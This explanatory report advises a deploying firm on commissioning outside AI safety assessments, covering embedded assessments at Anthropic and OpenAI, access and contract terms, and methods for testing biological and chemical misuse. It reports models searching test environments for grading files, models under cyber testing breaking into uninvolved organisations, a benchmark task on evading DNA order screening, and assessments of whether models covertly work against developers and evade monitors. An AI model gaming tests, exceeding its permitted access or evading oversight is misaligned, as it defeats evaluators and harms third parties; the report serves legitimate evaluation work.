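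In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first such assessment. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But working inside the developer doesn't guarantee full access. During the six-day inquiry at OpenAI into the attack on Hugging Face, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

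In dual-use work, embedding an assessor is more valuable for checking claims about the company's conduct, such as whether staff act on an alert about a suspicious customer, than for testing what a model can do. A biologist who wants to know whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory method will learn more from testing a version without safeguards than from a month of meetings.

### Two ways to grade access

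Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit of a developer can justify:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice as of January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
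- **AAL-3** would have the auditor take still fewer of the company's claims on trust. The paper considers it not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything material.

The bottom two levels of this scale are more informative than the top for a buyer in 2026, because they are the only ones now achievable. At these levels, a developer trying to mislead its auditor might succeed, so a report should say which facts the assessor took on trust. The levels are designed for developers, but the laboratory-assistant company's assessment would resemble AAL-1, since it covers one product and depends on documents that the company and the developer supply.

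More access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. RUSI, a British defence and security research institute, convened a task force on this problem with support from Google. The resulting report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), sorts technical access into three levels. At the first, sometimes called black-box access, an assessor sees little more than the model's final answers. At the second, the assessor may also, for example, see the model's raw reasoning or standing instructions, or be able to fine-tune it. At the third, white-box access, the assessor can examine or change the model's weights.

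The report's Access–Risk Matrix gives indicative severity ratings for seven risks across six types of access, from simple queries to the computing infrastructure. The risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the work ends. For each risk, the report suggests technical, procedural or contractual protections and assigns them to the developer, the assessor or both.

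Some of these risks have precedents. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. METR, an assessor, disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. However, according to the RUSI paper, some of the threats are hypothetical and companies disclose few incidents, so the ratings are informed opinion.

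A deploying firm can use the matrix to avoid some unnecessary precautions. The laboratory-assistant company doesn't hold the model's weights, so its assessor can't leak them. Its main risks are a stolen password, an exposed folder of hazardous answers, and a test account left open by mistake. But the matrix covers only technical access, so it doesn't help a firm decide whom an assessor may interview, which became the most contested term at OpenAI.

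### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to a Reuters story in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues describe the commitment by Anthropic's chief executive as ongoing, in contrast to METR's short earlier visits.

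Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

These terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, the evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge. The highest tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

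SecureBio, the evaluator whose work bears most directly on biological misuse, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. SecureBio's rules bar developers from removing results because they are unfavourable. This is hard to reconcile with a contract that lets the developer withhold approval to publish altogether, unless Anthropic has agreed to limit its grounds for refusing. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous risk report, so the arrangement can produce public findings. But if a later review never appears, outsiders will not be able to tell whether Anthropic blocked it.

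In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives two reasons for secrecy: some safety information would be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is particularly strong for biological risk. The second is harder for outsiders to assess because, as a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Another source said that Anthropic had since become more open.

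### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task.

| Assessor | Task | Access and time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, code, training data and monitoring records |
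| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably test its monitoring | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |

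In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward when it succeeds. All four projects concern how models behave during training or inside OpenAI. None is meant to test whether a customer could use a model to make a weapon, so a deploying firm shouldn't treat their reports as dual-use evidence.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, provide for two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property.

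Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't and OpenAI declines to confirm the remark, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a junior employee's mistake, but it also weakens interviews when there is no written record, which is when they are most useful.

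Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

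Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It could find a serious fault in the newest model it examines and be unable to tell the public. The committee will receive the complete report, so at least one body outside management will see such a finding. Sharing the complete report with such a committee is a good arrangement for other clients to copy, provided the committee is willing to act.

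Goodfire differs from the other three because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its project is best treated as outside help with engineering, and readers can look to the other three for independent judgements.

### Disputes over staffing and access

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of experience to draw on. He expects the six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access brings. John Strand, who owns another security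 firm, welcomes the arrangement as a rare voluntary step and hopes it will become standard.

Krell is right about coverage, but a small team can still find a good deal. In METR's pilot in March, one person found real faults in three weeks. A small team's size is no reason to doubt a problem it reports, but if it reports none, the reader needs to know which systems it examined and how long it spent on each.

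In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

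Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI called METR's first assessment "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the quotation comes from OpenAI's announcement. The clearest evidence is from Transluce, which says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, even though it has an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI. Judging by the published terms, OpenAI hasn't yet kept the September promise.

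OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list, and ask OpenAI for a statement about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims under review. A narrow assessment can be adequate for a narrow claim, but an assessor that can see only what bears on an agreed claim is less likely to find a problem nobody has thought of.

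#### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The three said afterwards that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise. After the November announcement Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He thinks embedded auditing will work only if auditors have the same access as employees and aren't just hired for a specific job.

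OpenAI presents the November agreements as a first phase of access. Boise State Public Radio's report gives no reason for the dismissals and doesn't show that contact with evaluators caused them. Korbak knows directly from his former role how OpenAI dealt with outsiders, but as a dismissed employee he may also have a grievance. His complaint about access is easier to check than the reason for his dismissal, and the assessors' own terms largely support the complaint.

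Staff who see a contact person leave, for whatever reason, may become more cautious with the next assessor. A client can reduce this problem by promising in writing not to punish honest answers and by letting the assessor interview staff without managers present. In October, METR asked developers to allow such interviews.

### Terms for the contract

The laboratory-assistant company is much smaller than OpenAI, but its contract has to deal with many of the same questions. It could use the following terms.

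| Term | Clause |
|---|---|
| Model version | Tests cover assistant release 1.0 on one named model version; the company reports any change within one working day |
| Time | Four weeks of testing from 11 January 2027, then two weeks for repairs and retests |
| Compute | $20,000 of model usage, which the assessor spends without approval |
| Data handling | Assessor uses a private copy of the product with no real customer uploads; its accounts close when the work ends |
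| Information hazards | Assessor decides what is too dangerous to include and keeps it in a restricted annex |
| Urgent findings | Assessor phones the chief operating officer within 24 hours, and the developer if the fault is in its model or filter |
| Redaction | Company has ten working days to request cuts, limited to trade secrets, personal data and security details |
| Liability | Company won't sue over authorised testing or an honest unfavourable conclusion; assessor remains liable for careless handling of data |
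| Retesting | Price includes one retest of each repaired safeguard; report lapses if the model, tools, filters or type of customer change |

The compute figure assumes three rounds of testing at $3 a run. The scope requires tests with and without the planning software, each under the relaxed and the ordinary filter, which makes four arrangements. With 50 tasks and ten attempts at each task in each arrangement, one round takes 2,000 runs and costs $6,000. The assessor will need a second round after it improves its prompts and a third after the company makes repairs, which brings the total to $18,000.

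Even if the assessor keeps its hazardous questions on an encrypted machine, the company's logs will hold those questions and the model's answers for 30 days, and the developer's logs may too. The contract should limit who can read those logs. It should also follow two principles in RUSI's report: give each person only the access their task requires, and set a date when that access ends.

The contract should keep information hazards separate from ordinary redactions, because the two protect different people. A biologist on the assessor's side should decide whether a passage would help someone make a weapon. The company should have no say in that decision, so that it can't present an embarrassing finding as a hazard. For each of its own redactions, the company should have to identify the permitted category. The report should state when a redaction affects its conclusions.

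Clients often want time to repair a fault before anyone publishes it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this one of seven principles for its assessors in September. The request is reasonable because attackers can use an unrepaired flaw, but it needs a deadline. Some repairs are quick. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined two flaws in ChatGPT Agent into an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). The laboratory-assistant company could have 30 days, after which the assessor may publish a description that omits the method.

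The liability clause protects the assessor only from its client. An assessor that tries to bypass a filter acts as a malicious user would, and the developer or a prosecutor may not be able to tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours, which are legal protections for researchers who test in good faith and follow established practice. Until those exist, the assessor needs written permission from every company whose systems it will test.

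The last clause in the table follows another of their recommendations, that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them fail. They point out that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of a change. Once a report lapses, the company's sales staff must stop showing it to customers, so the contract should also let the assessor tell the hospital group that it has lapsed.

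### What a deploying firm can't grant

The laboratory-assistant company can give its assessor access to the finished product, the planning software, its own filter, its method library and its staff. The developer controls access to everything else, including the version of the model without safeguards, the weights, the training data, the full results of the developer's biology tests, the inner workings of the developer's filter, and the people who built them. The company also can't guarantee that the model version will stay available, because the developer may withdraw it.

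A firm that runs an open-weight model can give an assessor more access. It can let the assessor examine the weights or remove the trained refusals, though it still can't supply the original training data or the developer's internal records.

There is no standard procedure for getting what the developer holds, and a small customer has little bargaining power. The best time to ask is before signing or renewing the supply contract. The company should first ask for permission to test, since the developer could otherwise suspend its account over hundreds of disguised requests for dangerous biology. It should also ask for notice before the developer withdraws the model version or changes the filter.

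To get the missing evidence, the company could propose a three-party agreement that gives the assessor limited access to the developer's version without safeguards. The company wouldn't need to see the full results. If the developer refuses to give access, it might agree to run the assessor's tasks itself and return only the scores. The assessor should then send its shared tasks and withhold its private ones.

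Written questions are cheaper still. METR's review of Anthropic's report relied partly on written answers, and a customer can try the same method with a shorter list. The laboratory-assistant company could ask:

1. Which version of the model did your biology tests cover, and were its safeguards off?
2. What does the relaxed filter allow that the ordinary one blocks?
3. Has an outside assessor tested the relaxed filter, and may ours read the report?
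4. Do you still monitor our users' conversations for misuse, and whom would you tell if you found any?

If the developer won't answer, the assessor can use the developer's published documents and outside reviews of them. It should then judge the product on the cautious assumption that a determined user will get past the developer's filter and use any ability the developer has reported for the model without safeguards. If the launch would be acceptable only with a reliable filter, and nobody outside the developer has tested that filter, the company should restore the ordinary filter or delay the launch.

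## Testing for biological and chemical misuse

An assessor has four main ways to test whether a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. From roughly least to most expensive, they are question sets, multi-step tasks that the model does itself, structured judgement by experts, and controlled trials with people. The cheaper methods measure what a model knows or can do, while only the trials directly measure uplift, which is how much the model helps people. For safety, trials use harmless materials or stop at a written plan.

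### Question sets

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can fix experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select exactly the true ones. A program marks the answers and gives no partial credit, so guessing rarely succeeds. The questions cover practical laboratory knowledge and leave out explicitly hazardous material.

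Models overtook human specialists on this test some time ago. On the original version, experts averaged 22% and recent models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio issued a new version in July 2026, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 open models on the 107 questions that don't need images. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, against 21.1% for human experts. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%. With so few questions, each of these model scores has a margin of error of nine or ten points either way, so the ranking near the top is unreliable.

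Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique published by the research organisation Epoch AI, argue that a model that does badly on such questions probably adds little risk, while a good score is highly ambiguous. SecureBio's leaders, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), accept this point in *SecureBio AI* and call the link between scores and real-world risk an open question. Leading models now beat the experts on the virology test, so it can no longer show that one of them adds little risk. It is still useful for comparing a new model with an old one, for example when a developer replaces the model behind a product.

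Chemistry has weaker question sets. The usual one is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has 408 questions with four options each. Ho and Berg think many of the Proxy's questions resemble a science quiz. In Reflection's tests, scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, and Reflection took Beam's 62.4% as a sign of limited ability. But Reflection didn't let the models write anything before answering. It compared the probabilities each model gave to the four answer letters and counted the most likely letter as the answer. That is weak elicitation for a model trained to reason at length first, and the scores probably understate what the models know.

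The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark uses 1,010 open-ended requests that cover every step towards an attack, including the non-biological ones. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on one model, which it doesn't name because the model refused so few requests. No program can reliably mark such long answers, so 15 specialists scored them for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public, and the likelihood that a user would accept the answer without looking further. The last score is useful because a convincing wrong answer may waste a malicious user's time.

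Such marking takes a lot of specialist time. Each specialist received 200 to 400 answers. If each answer took five minutes to score, 15 people with 300 answers each would need 375 hours in total. The result would still be a judgement of written answers, since nobody in the pilot tried to use them.

### Multi-step tasks

A model connected to software tools can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in three computer-based exercises: designing DNA fragments for assembly, evading DNA order screening, and programming a laboratory robot. Programs check most of the results against fixed criteria, which makes the scores easy to reproduce. However, a design that passes on a computer may still fail in a laboratory.

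Liu and colleagues tested part of that gap by having a person run one model's robot programs on real equipment and return any error messages to the model. All three attempts produced the intended DNA, which in this case was harmless. The success rate was higher than in simulation, probably because the model had to keep correcting its program until it ran.

All the models tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, but the expert baseline was modest. Liu and colleagues collected 175 hours of work from people with experience of both biology and programming, whose average scores were 20% to 33%. Between nine and 13 experts attempted each task, and they earned $200 for a task that could take five hours. A specialist with more time or a stronger motive might do considerably better.

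Refusals can hide a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the DNA-screening task on every attempt, so the test did not show whether they would have succeeded. An assessor who gets the same response needs access to a version without safeguards, or has to ask the developer to run the task.

In newer results, Beam averaged 27.9% on the screening task, but 51.6% when Reflection AI took the best of three attempts at each problem. An assessor should report both figures, because a malicious user can also try several times but has to recognise which attempt is good, and a novice often can't. Reflection also found that Beam and another model had searched their test environment for files about the marking. The models found nothing useful, but a successful search could inflate a score, and an assessor would notice it only by reading the records of what the model did.

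A task of this type is the most direct test of the laboratory-assistant company's planning software. The assessor can test the assistant with and without the software, giving it a faulty but harmless protocol and checking whether it finds and repairs the fault.

### Structured judgement by experts

In the simplest form of expert testing, a few specialists talk to the model and say whether they are worried. Structured judgement adds a scoring guide, several independent graders and a rule for settling disagreements.

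For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights had 67 specialists grade plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations read each plan, without knowing whether its writer had used a model. If two graders differed by three points or more on an 11-point scale, another expert also graded the plan. Using several graders limits the effect of one who is unusually strict or lenient, but it can't correct an error that the whole profession shares.

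#### The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 depended on far fewer people. The outside reviewers whose criticism appeared on LessWrong agreed with it, but noted that most of the evidence was specialists' opinions about the model's judgement, ideas and technical advice. Some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

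A panel of three can easily miss a dangerous ability. Suppose three in ten qualified chemists would notice a particular one because it falls within their specialty. The chance that three randomly chosen chemists would all miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. With ten chemists, it falls to about 3%. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for disclosing no preliminary outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other risks.

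The reviewers also worried about an automated task in which the model designs RNA sequences, because they estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times the model's resources. Participants could spend up to two or three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. For their estimate, the reviewers cited a price of $50 for a million tokens and pay of $150 to $250 an hour for scientists.

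Those prices give a higher range:

- Two hours at $150 cost $300, which is 6 times the price of the tokens.
- Three hours at $250 cost $750, which is 15 times the price of the tokens.
- If the processor cost $5 an hour, the model's total would be $60 and the range would be 5 to 12.5.

The ratio would fall to two only if the model's side cost at least $150, and two hours of one processor wouldn't normally add that much. The reviewers' estimate therefore looks low on their own figures, which strengthens their complaint.

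However, cost is a crude measure of effort. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, far more than anyone could write in three hours, and the people and the model had similar amounts of time. The ratio is a reason to suspect weak elicitation but doesn't prove it. As a better check, the reviewers recommend increasing the model's budget to see whether its score rises. Matching the cost of the human labour would take 6 to 15 million tokens. If the score stayed flat over that range, the original budget was probably enough.

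#### Setting an elicitation budget

The laboratory-assistant company can afford a small version of this check. The main tests should leave $2,000 of its budget for model usage. The assessor could take ten of the 50 tasks and run each five times at $9 an attempt and five times at $27, for a total of $1,800. If the assistant does clearly better at $27 than at the $3 used in the main tests, the main results understate its ability, and the assessor has to say so in the report.

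Better instructions, working tools and a person who corrects the model's mistakes can each matter as much to elicitation as extra tokens. The assessor should record all of these, because otherwise a later assessor who gets a higher score won't know whether the model or the testing has improved.

### Planning trials with people

A controlled trial gives the model to only one group of participants and compares the groups' results. The cheapest trials use only computer-based tasks, and their findings conflict.

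*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI and SecureBio, reports the largest effect. Novices worked on problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with the models also outperformed experts who had used only the internet.

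The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the virology test, the assisted novices scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, about half the score of the latest models. The novices evidently didn't know how to get the models' best answers, or which answers to trust. The study was small, with ten people doing most of the written tests and another 47 doing the longer computer-based work.

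The Amazon study was much larger, with 527 non-experts, and asked them for complete plans. Some participants worked with the internet only and some with an unreleased model. Others wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Gupta and colleagues set the threshold for material uplift in advance. On at least one measure, the gain had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans.

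The model crossed that threshold for radiological weapons but not for biological or chemical ones. Amazon then added protections, and the model no longer crossed it when the test was repeated. The finding of "no material uplift" for chemistry is only partly reassuring, because the model did help people improve the operational side of existing chemical plans. Graders also rated its instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases they judged and 19% of the biological ones. A model can evidently teach at that level without much improving the plans that non-experts write.

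Reflection's own trial shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Twenty novices had five hours to write a plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was too small for a firm comparison, yet concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group working without a model.

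### The 2025 laboratory trial

The most informative trial so far tested novices in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

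Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The five tasks together imitated the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

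Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). On the individual tasks, the results leaned the other way:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

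Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. People with models also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and compared how many people in each group reached each step. The share was larger in the model group for 21 of them.

So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a somewhat lower success rate with AI and one more than twice as high. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it suggests that these models didn't give novices a fivefold advantage on ordinary laboratory tasks.

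Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to acquire materials in secret, which made the work easier than a real attempt. But the models were less useful because participants could use them only during sessions, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build such models, helped fund the work and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design, and they registered their main comparison before the trial began.

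### Why the trial doesn't exclude uplift

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have been enough. But the work was much harder than expected, and so few participants succeeded that the trial lost most of its power.

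Suppose that the models really had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For rates of 0.066 and 0.132, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 320 people per group. The trial had fewer than a quarter as many in each group.

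The formula allows for an effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues tested only whether the models helped, which reduces the requirement to about 250, still more than three times what they had. They estimate that if the models doubled the odds of completion, which is close to doubling the rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

A client should be suspicious of any report that treats "no significant difference" as "no uplift", and should ask how large an uplift the trial could have missed. Recording how far participants got, as well as whether they finished, gives more information from the same number of people.

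### Do these tests measure weapons risk?

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological testing of eight AI companies in June 2025 and concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable an amateur to make a weapon. Scores on public question sets were mostly too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Companies disclosed too little about other tests for outsiders to judge them. Anthropic, for example, defined one danger level for Claude Opus 4 as five times a baseline of 25%, or 125%, and didn't state the maximum score.

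Ho and Berg also found that existing tests barely covered two practical obstacles: hands-on skill, which people learn by doing and can't easily put into words, and access to a suitable laboratory. Although the evidence of danger was weak, they thought that Anthropic had been largely justified in adding protections, because the evidence of safety was also weak.

RAND's Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessors have overrated tacit (unwritten) knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate. If they are right, text-based tests measure more of the danger than sceptics think. But neither example involved observing a novice do biological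 work with a model's help, and one determined bomb-maker's success is weak evidence of how many others would fail.

Olvera makes the opposing case in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, arguing that a weapon requires many physical steps, all of which must succeed. With seven steps and a 50% chance of success at each, the chance of completing them all is about 0.8%. That is a good reason to expect most attempts to fail, but it also means that small improvements across the steps can matter. If a model raised the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance would rise to 2.8%, about three and a half times as high. An assessor who measured a single step would see only a modest gain.

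The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Experts had expected the lack of a teacher to be a serious obstacle, but more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without one, which supports Brent and McKelvey. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This suggests that watching someone perform a technique still matters.

Both arguments may give too little weight to the models' mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If wrong advice held people back, more accurate models could produce more uplift even if hands-on skill remained a problem.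 The trial began in June 2025, so its reassuring result may no longer hold for the models a firm would deploy now.

The gap between computer and laboratory results fits this reading. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. The technician in the company's threat model has some of that training, so a trial with history students would probably understate the risk.

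Comparing test scores with real attacks cannot settle the dispute. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are extremely rare and that none on the feared scale has involved AI. An assessor could therefore only guess at the percentage chance of an attack, but can report how a model performed at a specified bottleneck, and should explain why that bottleneck would stop the person in the threat model.

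### Choosing methods for a budget and a threshold

The threshold determines who should take part in the test. For CB-1 and OpenAI's High level, the test should measure what people with basic training can do with the model. For CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level, the client needs specialists and hard research tasks, because a trial with novices can't show whether a model replaces a scarce expert.

Few assessors publish prices. The estimates below assume $200 an hour for specialists and $30 for trial participants, and leave out the assessor's own staff, equipment and premises.

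| Approximate budget | Concern: people with basic training, known weapons | Concern: experts, novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | Multi-step tasks in the finished product, with specialists grading a sample | Review of the developer's evidence by specialists in the relevant fields |
| $105,000 | The same, plus a planning trial with 80 people in each group | At least ten specialists, and hard tasks at rising model budgets |
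| $3 million or more | Laboratory trial with harmless materials | Trained scientists doing difficult harmless research with and without the model |

The first budget consists of the company's $20,000 for model usage and about $13,000 for two specialists to grade 200 answers, at ten minutes an answer. If 20% of people complete a harmless stand-in task without the planning software and 40% complete it with the software, the planning trial needs about 80 people in each group to detect the difference with 80% power. Paying all the participants for eight hours each would cost $38,000, and two graders spending half an hour on each plan would add $32,000.

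Almost no deploying firm could afford a laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling from 6.6%. Wages alone would cost about $2.8 million for 320 people in each group, attending as many sessions as Hong's participants did on average. Several developers could share that cost, and deploying firms could then use the published result.

The assessor should test the model alone before the client pays for a trial with novices. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone than novices did with them. If the model fails realistic troubleshooting tasks even with good tools and a generous budget, a novice using it will probably fail too, and the client can save the cost of a trial. If it succeeds, a trial is worth paying for, because the client still doesn't know whether a novice could use the model's help.

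Chemistry needs a larger share of the specialists' time because its question sets are poor and the best multi-step tasks come from biology. The laboratory-assistant company should shift some of its spending from running more chemistry questions to hiring a chemist who can judge complete answers.

The company has only four weeks for testing, which is not enough time to recruit participants and run a planning trial before its March launch. It should instead run the tasks in the finished product and have the specialists grade a sample of the answers without knowing which came from the version with the planning software. The company can then apply the launch rules it set in advance. If the results are unclear, it can run the trial later in the year with technicians as participants.

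## Testing for cyber misuse

In a cyber test, the model usually attempts an attack and the assessor checks whether it works. This is dangerous, and in 2026 models under test broke into organisations that had no part in the testing.

Assessors test models on isolated security puzzles, searches for flaws in real software, and attacks on simulated networks. All of these tests leave out much of what a real attacker faces, especially a security team that responds.

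### Isolated puzzles

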